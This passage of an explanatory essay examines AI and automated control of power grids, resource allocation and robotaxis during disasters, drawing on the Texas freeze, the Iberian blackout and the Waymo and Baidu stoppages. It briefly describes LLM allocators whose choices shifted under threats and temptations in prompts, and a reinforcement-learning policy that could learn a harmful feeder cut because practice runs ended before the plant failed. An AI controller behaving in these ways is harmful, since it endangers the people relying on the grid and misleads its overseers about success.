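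A separate program that checked each answer and described the error helped a great deal. With up to five attempts, Gemini's rate of valid answers stayed above 90% at 200 channels. On a less familiar problem that required satisfying an exact equality, however, its rate fell from 93.3% with 30 variables to 13.3% with 60, even with five attempts. Both models are well behind the best of late 2026, and newer ones would probably handle larger problems. But a city can have thousands of feeders, crews and road links, and there is little reason to use a language model for arithmetic that a solver does exactly.

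It is more sensible for the language model to translate the problem from words into mathematics and for a solver to solve it. The translation is then the weak point, because if it leaves out a limit, the solver will correctly solve the wrong problem. *MiniOpt* (2026) trained small language models for this kind of work. The smaller version solved 93% of the problems on one widely used benchmark but only 17% on a benchmark of industrial problems.

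Agents that plan with disaster tools make related mistakes. Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026) found in *DisasterBench* that the first error in a plan was usually choosing the wrong tool or giving a tool the wrong parameters. When a tool controls a physical device, a wrong parameter could select the wrong power line. *Autonomous Collaborative Scheduling of Time-dependent UAVs, Workers and Vehicles for Crowdsensing* (2025) reported that several leading models often overlooked constraints when they scheduled drones, workers and vehicles after a disaster.

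Language models also bring priorities of their own when nobody specifies the objective in full. Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, had 20 models hand out paid-work-like tasks to 12 recipients of unequal ability. Giving tasks to the ablest recipients raised the return, and spreading the tasks around made the shares more equal. The score multiplied the two:

score = (1 − Gini) × return

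The Gini coefficient is 0 when everyone gets the same amount and approaches 1 when one recipient gets everything.

The best of the 20 models scored 30.1. Random assignment scored 27.6, which beat 15 of the models, and a rule that always chose the recipient with the fewest tasks scored 36.5. Shi and colleagues conclude that most of the models favour efficiency over equality, but the models gained little efficiency from sharing less equally than random assignment did. A simple rule that pursued efficiency alone achieved a much higher return than any model and a better overall score, 31.2.

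The recipients were smaller language models answering test questions, and the allocators kept only the last three turns, which may have put them at a disadvantage. The ranking is therefore poor evidence of how a 2026 model would allocate ambulances. Threats and temptations in the prompt also changed how the models allocated resources, which is more worrying for emergency use.

### A missing link between gas and power

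The most dangerous allocation errors can occur when the solver works perfectly. Suppose a grid operator must cut 40 MW and can do it by disconnecting either of two feeders, the lines that carry power from a substation to customers. Feeder A serves 30,000 people. Feeder B serves 200 people and a compressor that pushes gas to a 150 MW power plant. Let a and b be 1 if the controller cuts that feeder and 0 if it doesn't. To cut off the fewest people, it solves

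minimise 30,000a + 200b, subject to 40a + 40b ≥ 40

The controller cuts feeder B, which stops the compressor. The plant then runs out of fuel and the grid loses 150 MW. At feeder A's ratio of 750 people per megawatt, making up for that loss means disconnecting another 112,500 people. In total, the controller disconnects about 112,700 people to spare 30,000.

The calculation had no errors, but it left out the effect of losing the plant. Cutting feeder B satisfied every limit in the problem, so a program that checked the plan against those limits would have approved it. If cutting feeder B makes the plant fail with probability q, the expected number of people cut off is 200 + 112,500q, and cutting feeder A is better whenever q is above about 26%. A rough suspicion that the plant depends on feeder B is therefore enough to change the decision, even if the operator doesn't know the link in detail.

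The mistake is harder to notice because the plant may not fail immediately. Gas already in the pipe can keep it running for a while, so the controller would measure a 40 MW drop in demand and record a success. A reinforcement-learning policy could learn to choose feeder B if each practice run ended before the plant failed.

### Texas, February 2021

Texas grid operators made a similar error during a severe freeze in February 2021. They were following fixed plans without AI, so the case is an analogy. Many power stations failed, and operators ordered load shedding that reached 20,000 MW. More than 4.5 million people lost power, some for as long as four days. At least 210 people died, most from causes connected to the outages.

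*The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021), by FERC (the US federal energy regulator) and NERC, found that load-shedding plans in Texas protected critical customers such as hospitals, but not most of the gas production and processing facilities surveyed. Operators therefore cut power to some of the facilities that supplied fuel to power stations that the grid badly needed.

This loop made the crisis worse, but it wasn't the main cause. FERC and NERC attribute 58% of the fall in gas production to freezing and other weather effects, and 23.5% to loss of power (another passage gives 21.5%). The weather also caused some of those power losses, and the investigators could not separate them from deliberate cuts. They conclude only that load shedding "partially contributed". Of the gas-fired generating units that had trouble getting fuel, 60% had failed or reduced output before operators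 shed any load.

Investigators had documented the link between gas and power long before the freeze. After a cold spell in 2011, they named load shedding, frozen wells and icy roads as the three main causes of lost gas production. Yet the state's application form for critical status excluded "field services", which may have discouraged gas producers from applying. ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, left the disconnections to local utilities and did not foresee their effect on gas supply.

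An AI working from the same lists would probably have cut the same circuits, only faster. A language model might have been more useful months earlier, reading the 2011 findings and pointing out that the gas facilities were missing from the lists while an engineer still had time to check.

People also worked around the gap during the freeze. Two utilities in a neighbouring grid region contacted gas companies, then either kept the companies' power on or confirmed that the companies had their own generators. An AI controller could do the same only if its designers had given it a way to contact the companies.

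Texas has since passed a law that requires officials to map the electricity supply chain, update the map every year and make rules for designating critical gas facilities. However, protecting more circuits means longer outages for the rest. ERCOT had to reserve at least 25% of demand for automatic load shedding, in addition to the protected customers, and utilities struggled to rotate outages among the remaining circuits. After the city of Denton lost its gas supply, it had few good options left and cut power to nursing homes and water pumping stations.

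### When data stand in for need

A gas producer that never filed the form looked like any other customer to the utility. An allocation system can overlook people in the same way, because it rarely measures need directly. It uses a proxy, such as emergency calls, social media posts or the value of property at risk, and groups that score lower on the proxy get less help.

Suppose two districts each have 1,000 households that need rescuing. In one, 60% of them call for help, but in the other only 20% do, because the rest have no working phone, don't speak the dispatcher's language or don't expect anyone to come. A controller that divides 80 crews in proportion to calls sends 60 to the first district and 20 to the second, although the need is equal. It counts households that don't call as safe, the same mistake that failed sensors can cause. If people stop calling after help fails to arrive,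 a model trained on those calls will make the split more unequal next time. Using social media posts to measure need has the same problem, since posting requires a phone, power, a signal and an account.

Property values distort the allocation even when the data are complete. Suppose a city has one pump and two streets about to flood. One street has 50 homes worth $800,000 each, and the other has 200 homes worth $150,000 each. If flooding would destroy a fifth of each home's value, the losses would be $8 million on the first street and $6 million on the second. A controller that minimises financial loss would protect the street with 50 homes and let the street with 200 flood.

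These examples show how the bias arises but don't measure how large it is in practice. The evidence from aid programmes comes from registers and vulnerability maps rather than connected devices. Haas (2025) argues in *How AI learns and what it misses* that humanitarian AI often learns from data collected for other purposes, and that the resulting blind spots undermine impartiality, the principle that aid should be given according to need. Aaron Opdyke, a disaster risk specialist at the World Bank, told a panel reported by ADF Magazine that predictions are less reliable where governments lack the data that AI needs. Those places may also have the fewest resources to cope with a wrong prediction.

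The method used to rank vulnerability can matter as much as the data. SAPEA describes a comparison of two ways to rank the communes of Burkina Faso by social vulnerability. One combined indicators chosen on theoretical grounds, and the other derived the pattern statistically. Both used the same datasets, yet many communes that ranked among the most vulnerable under one method ranked among the least vulnerable under the other. Vulnerability cannot be measured directly to check which ranking is right. If a city tells its controller to serve the most vulnerable first, whoever chooses the ranking method therefore makes a large part of the decision.

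People also need a way to correct the system's mistakes. The National's *Should we trust AI with humanitarian aid?* (2026), an opinion article, gives the anecdotal example of two Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh. One was wrongly removed from a food register, and a chatbot passed her case to a human decision-maker, who restored her aid within a day. The other, an elderly man who could not update his biometric data, lost his aid and had no way to appeal. Harvard Humanitarian Initiative's *Power, governance, and accountability in humanitarian artificial intelligence* argues that communities have a legitimate claim to explanations and audits when automated systems allocate aid.

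A person waiting for rescue may not have time to appeal. For fast decisions, the city would have to check for unequal treatment beforehand by running the controller on past disasters and comparing how much need it leaves unmet in each group. That test requires an independent measure of need, such as a door-to-door survey, because measuring need from the calls would reproduce their bias.

### Whether an AI should make these choices

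Tina Comes, a professor at TU Delft who chaired the SAPEA review, argues that AI can help collect and analyse information in a crisis but should not make the moral choices. The review's reasons are that designers have no agreed way to turn abstract values such as solidarity and dignity into an objective, and that an AI cannot take part in the democratic debate through which people negotiate conflicts between values. The review also questions whether an AI has any mandate to make such decisions, or even to support them. It warns that officials who routinely pass hard choices to a language model may become worse at making them.

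The generator example illustrates why this argument is strong. Calculating that the care home has more expected deaths than the clinic doesn't settle whether 120 residents at moderate risk should come before three patients who will probably die.

The main reply is that human triage is also inconsistent and biased. Under pressure, people concentrate on what is close and immediate, overlook information that doesn't fit their view and often fail to correct an early mistake. Time pressure can also make them favour equal shares over efficient ones, so an official might ration differently during an emergency than in a planning meeting. A solver with fixed settings treats identical cases the same way, and an auditor can rerun it on thousands of old cases to look for bias, which isn't possible with a human dispatcher.

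This is a good argument for solvers but a weaker one for language models, whose allocations changed in response to threats and temptations in Shi and colleagues' tests. Consistency also means that a biased rule makes the same mistake in every district. Adding a person to the process may not cancel the bias. SAPEA warns that people may accept AI output that fits what they already believe and discard the rest. A fair test would give people and an AI the same disaster to manage and compare who went without help under each.

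Part of the disagreement disappears if choosing priorities is kept separate from applying them. Load-shedding plans already put hospitals ahead of homes, and relays carry out their part of those plans too quickly for people to debate. Comes's argument is more convincing as a rule about who sets the ranking than as a ban on automating it. Elected officials could decide before a disaster whether ventilator patients come first, publish the decision and have a solver apply it. This would also fit the position of the EU's chief scientific advisors, reported in UCP Knowledge Network's *Responsible AI for Disaster Management*, that AI tools must not replace inclusive decision-making.

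A ranking set in advance covers only the situations the people who wrote it thought of. If a duty officer learns about the compressor on feeder B ten minutes before the cut, the officer needs the authority to change the plan and a quick way to do it.

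## What happens when many devices act on one command

Once a controller has decided who gets power, it can send a command to thousands of devices in one message. Switching off one water heater for an hour harms nobody, and the household may not notice. But if 400,000 water heaters switch off in the same second, the grid loses as much demand as two large nuclear reactors supply. Each heater has worked as its maker intended, so testing a single heater would not have revealed the problem.

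Devices normally switch on and off at different moments, so most of the changes cancel out, an effect engineers call load diversity. For example, if 500,000 air conditioners each draw 3 kW and run 40% of the time, about 200,000 of them are on at any moment, using 600 MW. If they switch independently, the total typically varies by only about 1 MW. Real demand varies more because hot weather makes more units run at once, but that change usually takes hours, while a shared command can remove the diversity within a second.

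### How fast the frequency moves

The large generators on a grid turn in step, and their speed sets the frequency, which is 50 hertz in Europe. If demand suddenly drops, the turbines keep delivering the same power for a moment and the surplus speeds the generators up. If demand suddenly exceeds supply, they slow down. The initial rate of change is

df/dt = (ΔP × f₀) / (2 × H × S)

Here ΔP is supply minus demand, f₀ is the nominal frequency and S is the total capacity of the system. H is the inertia constant, the number of seconds that the energy stored in the spinning machines could supply that capacity.

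Suppose an AI controller switches off 400,000 devices of 5 kW each, which removes 2,000 MW of demand. On a 50-hertz grid with a capacity of 50,000 MVA (megavolt-amperes, roughly equivalent to megawatts here) and an inertia constant of 4 seconds, the frequency rises at

(2,000 × 50) / (2 × 4 × 50,000) = 0.25 hertz per second

The machines store 4 × 50,000, or 200,000, megawatt-seconds of energy, and the surplus adds 2,000 each second, which is 1%. Energy grows with the square of speed, so 1% more energy means about 0.5% more speed. This raises the grid's 50-hertz frequency by about 0.25 hertz each second. Switching off one device on the same grid changes the frequency by less than a millionth of a hertz per second.

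The frequency would rise at this rate only until other controls respond. Under European rules, power stations must start correcting the frequency within two seconds but may take up to 30 seconds to respond in full, according to a summary of the Iberian blackout by the German university FAU (2025). At 0.25 hertz per second, the frequency would rise from 50 to 50.5 hertz in two seconds. For comparison, relays in the south-eastern United States start to disconnect customers when the frequency is 0.5 to 0.7 hertz too low.

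A command that is safe one day can be dangerous on another because inertia depends on which power stations are running. Solar panels and batteries have no heavy rotor, and they connect to the grid through inverters, electronic converters that add no inertia unless programmed to imitate it. *Rethinking the green power grid for stability, not just for climate* (2026) gives an inertia estimate of 2.19 to 2.69 seconds for Spain and Portugal at the time of their 2025 blackout. With that inertia, the 2,000 MW in the example would change the frequency by 0.37 to 0.46 hertz per second.

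The effect also depends on the size of the grid. If an earthquake splits off a part with only 5,000 MVA, 40,000 devices are enough to change its frequency at the original rate of 0.25 hertz per second. A limit on the number of devices per command is therefore not much use unless the controller adjusts it to the size of the grid that is still connected.

### Rebound

Switching devices back on can cause more trouble than switching them off. After a long shutdown on a hot day, every home in the air-conditioning example is warmer than its thermostat setting. When the controller lets the air conditioners run again, all 500,000 may start together and draw 1,500 MW, up from 600 MW before the shutdown.

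A controller that recorded a 600 MW drop might wait until the grid had 700 MW to spare and then restore every unit. The units would draw 1,500 MW, leaving the grid 800 MW short. If they all started in the same instant on the 50,000 MVA grid, the jump in demand would initially pull the frequency down by about 0.19 hertz per second. That could trigger the automatic load shedding that the shutdown was supposed to prevent.

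Demand also stays high after the air conditioners restart. A two-hour shutdown postpones up to 1,200 megawatt-hours of cooling. At 900 MW above normal, the air conditioners would need about 80 minutes to catch up. The actual time would be somewhat shorter because a warm house takes in less heat from outside. The units gradually return to running at different times because some homes cool faster than others. Letting them restart in groups spreads out the peak, but some households wait longer in the heat.

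*Residential Peak Load Reduction via Direct Load Control under Limited Information* (2026) describes a field pilot with heat pumps and water heaters. It compared individual control of each device with ripple control, an older method in which a utility broadcasts a switching signal over the power lines. On winter days, individual control lowered the peaks by an average of 2 to 5 kW compared with ripple control, but did not lower them compared with leaving the devices alone. The broadcast signal had probably caused many devices to run at the same time, and individual control only reversed that effect. The pilot was small and is evidence about automated load control in general, so it can't show how 500,000 air conditioners would behave after a blackout.

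### The Colorado thermostats

On 30 August 2022, with temperatures in the Denver area above 90°F (32°C), the utility Xcel Energy locked the thermostats of about 22,000 Colorado customers for several hours. One man's thermostat was stuck at 78 or 79°F (about 26°C), according to Denver7's *Thousands of Xcel customers locked out of thermostats during 'energy emergency'*, and others reported temperatures as high as 88°F (31°C) at home. Emmett Romine, an Xcel vice president, blamed an unexpected outage in Pueblo combined with the heat and heavy use of air conditioning. It was the first time in the programme's six years that customers could not override an adjustment.

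The customers had joined a demand-response programme called AC Rewards, which paid them $100 for enrolling and $25 a year in return for letting Xcel adjust their thermostats on hot days. They could normally opt out, but Boston 25 News reported that the terms made an exception for rare system emergencies. The man with the locked thermostat told Denver7 that he had no idea this could happen.

Xcel already knew that customers were poorly informed. Consultants had surveyed them about the 2020 season, when a typical event raised the thermostat setting by 4°F for four or six hours. Four months before the lock, the company promised better communication in Xcel Energy's *Summary of 60-Day Notice* (2022), which reports that relatively few customers remembered any advance notice. The survey also suggests why a utility would want a lock, since a reduction in electricity use is hard to rely on in an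 emergency if it shrinks when people notice it. On average, 20% of customers said they had opted out of an event, but the figure was 44% among those who knew that one was happening.

But the override also lets someone correct a decision that is wrong for one home. Xcel could not tell from a thermostat reading whether a resident had a heart condition or was caring for a baby. Xcel's control over cooling also confused some customers. A woman in Greeley paid $99 for a repair visit when her house reached 80°F, and the technician found nothing wrong with her air conditioner. She was not in AC Rewards, but ten years earlier she had joined another Xcel programme that could switch the unit off. Another customer told Denver7 that he had never enrolled in AC Rewards and that Xcel had locked his thermostat anyway.

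A week after the event, Romine said that there might be more events if the heat continued and that Xcel would look at improving its notices. Xcel Energy currently promises on its enrolment page that customers can opt out of "any event, any time", and mentions no exception for emergencies. But Google's instructions for Xcel customers with Nest thermostats still provide for special "critical" events when the grid is in serious need, so it is unclear whether Xcel has given up the power to lock a thermostat. During a heatwave in August 2025, Xcel Energy (2025) asked customers to set their own thermostats to 78°F or higher.

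News accounts of the lock describe a decision by the utility and mention no AI, so the case is an analogy for AI control. The lock was also too small to threaten the grid. Xcel had forecast that residential demand response would cut demand by about 32 MW in 2022, less than a sixtieth of the 2,000 MW in the frequency example. The case is better evidence about consent. A company can get legal permission to control a device years before using it, and by then many owners will have forgotten what they signed or will never have understood it.

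### Controllers that react to each other

Several controllers can also destabilise a grid even if each would work well alone. Suppose the grid is 500 MW short and two companies each control many home devices. Each company's controller measures the shortage and cuts its customers' demand by 500 MW, which leaves the grid with a surplus of 500 MW. Each controller then restores 500 MW of demand, and the shortage returns.

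If n controllers act at the same time and each corrects a fraction g of the imbalance it measures, then

next imbalance = (1 − n × g) × present imbalance

If one controller corrects the whole imbalance, it solves the problem in a single step. If two controllers each try to correct all of it, the grid swings between shortage and surplus indefinitely. With three, the swings double each time, from 500 MW short to 1,000 MW over to 2,000 MW short. The swings die out only if n × g is less than 2, where n is the number of controllers and g is the share of the imbalance each one tries to correct. Real grids have other controls that dampen such swings, and the number of devices the companies can switch also limits their size. Power stations that regulate frequency mostly avoid the problem because each one makes an agreed share of the correction.

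An AI controller could overcorrect a power imbalance even if there was no fault in its training. If it trained as the only controller on a simulated grid, it would have scored best by correcting the whole imbalance. That policy becomes dangerous when a second company installs a similar system, because both controllers then try to correct the whole imbalance. Neither company can see this distribution shift in its own data.

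CSIS suggests that individual AI agents could follow each household's preferences on temperature, car charging and batteries. Differences between households would restore some of the diversity that a broadcast command removes. But if the agents share a model and receive the same price forecast, many may still charge cars at the same minute, with the same effect on the grid as a broadcast command.

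### The Iberian blackout

On 28 April 2025, automatic devices in Spain reacted one after another to rising voltage, and each reaction raised the voltage further. More than 50 million people lost power, for up to 12 hours in Portugal and 16 hours in parts of Spain, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, which summarises the final European report.

The explanation depends on reactive power, which flows back and forth between equipment and the grid in every cycle and does no useful work. Supplying it to the grid raises the voltage, and absorbing it lowers the voltage. Lightly loaded high-voltage lines supply reactive power, so other equipment has to absorb it to keep the voltage down. In Spain, power stations absorbed much of it.

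In the half hour before the blackout, power on the European grid swung back and forth in two episodes. Operators in Spain and France calmed the swings by reducing the flow between the two countries and switching on extra lines, but this also raised the voltage, which is how the trouble began. Operators had also disconnected some of the reactors that hold voltage down, because voltage was low during parts of those episodes. A controller whose objective was to stop the swings would have met that objective at this point.

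From 12:32:00, large renewable plants reduced their output by about 500 MW within 48 seconds. Spanish rules had them run at a fixed power factor, so they absorbed reactive power in proportion to the active power they produced, whatever the voltage. As their output fell, they absorbed roughly 100 MVAr (the unit of reactive power) less, according to *The Iberian Blackout* (Albustami and Taha, 2025). The first major disconnection, the loss of a transformer near Granada, removed another 165 MVAr of absorption. This raised the voltage at other plants, where relays disconnected more generators about 19 seconds later.

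| Automatic equipment | What it was set to do | Effect during the blackout |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Renewable plants at fixed power factor | Absorb reactive power in proportion to output | Absorbed less as output fell, which raised the voltage |
| Overvoltage relays at power plants | Disconnect equipment before high voltage damages it | Removed more absorption and raised the voltage at other plants |
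| Rooftop solar inverters | Disconnect when the local voltage is too high | Removed generation that grid operators could not see |
| Load-shedding relays | Cut demand when frequency falls | Raised the voltage further by removing demand |
| Direct-current link to France | Hold exports constant | Kept taking power out of Spain until 12:33:24 |

Owners have good reason to use relays that disconnect a transformer before high voltage destroys it. But investigators found that some plants had set their relays to trip below the required voltage, and that some relays tripped without the delay that would have let a brief spike pass. Spain also allowed its 400 kV grid to reach 435 kV, while some plants only had to stay connected up to that voltage. Those plants could therefore disconnect while the grid was still within its limits.

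Operators in the control room could not see the whole problem. When the Granada transformer disconnected, the voltage on its transmission side was 417.9 kV, within both the Spanish limit and the stricter European limit of 420 kV. Albustami and Taha note that overvoltage relays of this kind measure the voltage inside the plant or its local network, which can be higher relative to its own limit. An AI that read only transmission voltages would have had no direct sign that the relay was about to disconnect the transformer.

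Grid frequency gave little warning either. Spain had lost about 2.5 GW of generation by 12:33:18, and the peninsula's frequency began its final fall about a second later. Until then, Spain and Portugal were synchronized with the rest of continental Europe, whose generators shared the imbalance. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* quotes the expert panel's conclusion that even much higher inertia would not have kept the peninsula synchronized. A safety test based on the frequency formula would have missed this danger because the formula does not include voltage.

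ENTSO-E attributes the blackout to a combination of factors, none of them an AI system. The equipment followed fixed settings, and people switched the reactors by hand. The case is still a useful analogy for AI control, because the failure did not depend on the method each device used to determine when to disconnect. A model in each plant, trained only to protect that plant's equipment, could have disconnected the plant at much the same voltage.

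The blackout also doesn't support putting people back in charge, since the operators were too slow to stop it. The panel recommends switching reactors automatically and having renewable plants respond directly to the voltage. Both changes would add automation that counteracts a rising voltage.

Software could help by predicting the effects of a disconnection before it happens. Albustami and Taha developed a method that predicts the voltage at each relay after a given event and looks for a fast correction. In simulations, including one that reproduced the Iberian mechanism on a grid with 2,000 connection points, no plant it classified as safe tripped within the period it checked. The method uses equations of the grid's physics instead of a trained model, but it needs the relay settings or reliable bounds on them, which are hard to get. An AI controller would need this data before a blackout.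 Even afterwards, the official investigators had significant difficulty obtaining good data from several Spanish generation and distribution companies, Gouverneur (2025) reported in *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025*.

### Cascades between infrastructures

The blackout spread beyond the grid to railways, traffic signals and telecommunications. Distribution companies and power plants lost voice communications, which Power Magazine lists among the problems that slowed the grid's restoration. Attempts to restart the grid from local power plants failed in several regions, including Galicia and Andalusia. Uncontrolled solar generation made small restarted sections hard to keep stable. This is a form of rebound in which supply, rather than demand, returns at the wrong moment.

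A simple calculation shows why such loops matter. Suppose that every megawatt lost leads, through failed pumps, phone masts or fuel supplies, to the loss of another k megawatts. An initial loss of D then grows to

D + kD + k²D + … = D / (1 − k)

as long as k is less than 1. If a controller cuts 40 MW and k is 0.2, the total is 50 MW. At 0.8 it is 200 MW, and at 0.9 it is 400 MW. A small error in k matters most when the systems are closely linked. If k is 1 or more, the losses continue until something breaks the loop or there is nothing left to lose. Real values of k change as a disaster goes on, so the formula is a guide to the danger and can't forecast a particular blackout.

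Delayed effects make k hard to measure. Suppose the controller in the imagined city cuts power to a district with a water pumping station and several phone masts. The water tower keeps the taps running and batteries keep the masts working, so for a few hours the cut seems to have no side effects. When the batteries run out, the masts fail and the controller can no longer reach thermostats in neighbouring districts. If those thermostats return to their normal settings when they lose contact, demand rises while the grid is short of power. Repair crews also lose phone service, and they may already be stuck at junctions without traffic signals.

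Restoring power can start another loop. The pumps run at full power to refill the tower while the district's air conditioners restart. If a separate AI controls the water system and is trying to refill the tower quickly, it will add demand when the grid is least able to meet it. The power controller may then cut power to the district again, which would stop the pumps and leave residents without water or electricity, even though both systems were pursuing sensible goals.

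The AI itself can be part of the loop. Pendleton and colleagues point out that AI needs power, water and telecommunications, while the operators of those services increasingly need AI. A controller could cut off the feeder that supplies its own data centre, or a phone mast that carries its commands. To avoid this, its designers need a map of those connections, including those that belong to other companies. Texas now requires such a map for its electricity supply chain. A city that let an AI switch its power would also need to map its water, phones and traffic signals, and record how long their backup batteries last.

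## When the network fails or human operators cannot keep up

Many AI controllers need a network, and people to help with situations the software can't reliably handle. A disaster can cut the network and leave the staff with more requests than they can answer. Robotaxi companies, which use AI to control their cars, have probably experienced both problems. In San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's remote staff fell behind during a blackout. In Wuhan in March 2026, Baidu's cars stopped all over the city, most likely because they lost contact with the company's servers.

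### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes a car also sends a remote assistant a request to confirm that it is safe to cross. The assistants give advice that the driving software can use or reject, and they don't steer the car, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). But a car that has sent a request at a dark signal waits there until someone answers.

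This worked for most of the afternoon. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the company's first account, reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. In a later filing to California's utilities regulator, Waymo (2026) said the trouble began at about 5 p.m., five hours after the first signals failed. Requests rose well above normal, answers took longer, and some cars waited at junctions on already congested streets. At about 5:55 p.m. the company suspended rides and stepped up its efforts to park the cars or return them to their depots.

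Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo vehicles spent time in the blackout area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. After over 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. Staff or first responders had to fetch the car in the remaining cases, of which there were at least 63 according to SFCTA, the county transportation authority. Waymo says that some of the stops had other causes, such as heavy traffic, and that some of the fetched cars were parked out of the way.

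In its summary, SFCTA counts the 1,593 stops as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, almost twice as many as were in the area. The total also doesn't distinguish two-minute stops from 50-minute ones. An ambulance crew would most want to know how long the cars obstructed traffic, but Waymo declined to say at a public hearing in March 2026.

SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) gives the city's account. The agency filed it in February, also on behalf of the police, fire and emergency departments. It lists 42 incidents involving robotaxis between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Between about 3 and 8 p.m., emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent a total of two hours and 36 minutes on the line. One employee stayed on for 53 minutes, mostly on hold. The mayor eventually contacted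 the company himself.

An ambulance that set out at 5:14 p.m. came across a disabled Waymo. Staff called the hotline at 5:28 to have the car moved, and called again at 5:55 to ask when a Waymo team would arrive. The ambulance reached its destination 40 minutes late. At about the same time, another Waymo blocked Grant Avenue while a fire crew was trying to reach a burning building, though other firefighters had reached it within four minutes. At 5:32 the city had told robotaxi companies to avoid the area, and 21 minutes later a dispatcher was still on hold. A third car was in the way at the substation fire, and firefighters had to move it before more engines could get in.

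SFMTA warns that it can be difficult to separate the effects of the stranded cars from those of the blackout. Emergency calls were about 40% above average, and the large majority had nothing to do with robotaxis. Dark traffic signals would have jammed the streets even if every car had had a driver. But the city's records probably leave out many incidents, because staff had more urgent work. Waymo knows of two cases in which first responders moved its cars, while the city found at least four. The evidence shows that robotaxis held up emergency crews, but it is not good enough to estimate how much of the evening's disruption they caused.

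Most of the city's reports came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended rides but while its cars still had to cross dark junctions to reach a depot. The hotline had also failed before. During an emergency on 8 June 2025, dispatchers made five calls and spent 38 minutes on the line, but got no effective response until the mayor sent a text message.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed, and called the event an "operational management failure". The cars followed their rules, but the rule that they request confirmation was part of the problem. Waymo says it introduced these requests out of caution during its early deployment and had not yet adapted them to its current scale.

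### Why the requests arrived together

Robotaxis normally run into trouble at different times and places, so a small staff can help a large fleet. Air conditioners have the same load diversity, since they don't normally all start at once. A blackout removes this diversity among robotaxis because hundreds of cars meet the same unfamiliar situation in the same hour.

A simple queue shows how quickly this can stop a fleet. Let N be the number of cars, T the minutes each car drives between requests, c the number of operators and s the minutes an operator needs for each request. When every operator is busy, they answer c/s requests a minute. The cars that are still driving make 1/T requests a minute each. A stopped car makes no new requests, so the queue stops growing once the remaining cars make requests only as fast as the operators answer them. At that point

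cars driving = c × T / s

cars stopped = N − (c × T / s)

If 829 cars each make a request after every ten minutes of driving, and 70 operators take three minutes per request, the operators can keep about 233 cars moving. The other 596 are stopped, 70 of them with an operator and 526 waiting for one. If each request takes one minute, only 129 cars are stopped.

| Driving time between requests | Time per request | Operators | Cars stopped at any moment | Average length of a stop |
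| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 minutes | 3 minutes | 70 | About 24 | 3 minutes |
| 10 minutes | 3 minutes | 70 | About 596 | 26 minutes |
| 10 minutes | 1 minute | 70 | About 129 | Just under 2 minutes |
| 10 minutes | 3 minutes | 200 | About 190 | 3 minutes |
| 40 minutes | 3 minutes | 70 | About 58 | 3 minutes |

Requests are about ten times as frequent in the second row as in the first, but 25 times as many cars are stopped. A company that watched only the first situation would see 24 of its 70 operators busy and conclude that it had plenty of staff. The time each request takes matters as much as how often requests arrive, and it is likely to rise in a disaster because the streets are harder to judge.

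Reducing requests helps more than hiring operators. With 200 operators the queue nearly disappears, but about 190 cars are still stopped because each waits three minutes for its answer. If each car sends only one request every 40 minutes, just 58 are stopped, with no extra staff. Waymo has mainly worked on reducing requests. It can now mark an area as blacked out so that cars there send fewer requests, and an internal alert warns staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase.

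The rates in this example are assumptions, and the real queue was probably much shorter. The 829 cars were not all in the area at once, and 70 is roughly the number of assistants Waymo had on duty worldwide in February 2026, when its entire fleet was 3,000 vehicles. The 7,000 crossings also average only eight or nine per car over the day, so a request every ten minutes is too high for the whole day, although the rate may have been much higher around 5 p.m. Outsiders can't replace these guesses with real figures. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office based on letters to seven companies, states that all seven refused to say how often their cars need human help.

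The order in which operators answer requests also matters. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who works on automated driving, points out that some of the stalled robotaxis were blocking others. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, he argues that a poor system for sorting requests can cause longer delays than the staff shortage alone would. If ten cars are stuck in a line, none can move until an operator answers the request from the front car. A system that treats each car as a separate case and handles requests in the order they arrived may answer the other nine first.

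### Wuhan

On the evening of 31 March 2026, robotaxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped in the middle of roads across Wuhan, although there was no blackout or storm. Police received the first reports at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin Global's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). A traffic officer said at least 100 vehicles were affected, as reported in Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026).

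One passenger's car stopped on an elevated section of a ring road, and his 20-minute trip took nearly two hours. He told Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, that he could open the doors but stayed inside because of the traffic. Customer service did not answer his calls. *Baidu Robotaxis Freeze Mid-Ride in Wuhan, Trap Passengers* (Insurance Journal, 2026) describes another passenger who called more than a dozen times over 30 minutes before he reached someone, who told him to stay in the car. After an hour he called the police, who arranged for a person to drive the car somewhere safe. Police reported no injuries, but videos showed that other vehicles had rear-ended some of the stopped cars.

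The police blamed a "system failure". Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that a broken link between the cars and Baidu's servers was more likely than a fault in the driving software. 凤凰网's column *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) states as fact that the lost link triggered a "minimum risk" routine that stopped the cars where they were. Baidu has not confirmed this and, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026), had still not published the cause when the service partly reopened in August. *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis après les incidents* (San Vicente, 2026) reports that China suspended robotaxi permits for several months after the stoppage.

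If Zhu is right, the two stoppages need different remedies. More assistants or fewer requests would have kept more cars moving in San Francisco, but extra assistants would not have helped in Wuhan, because the cars could not have received their answers. Passengers who relied on the same company for help were also stuck. One car's screen displayed a message that staff would arrive in five minutes, but The Republic reports that nobody came.

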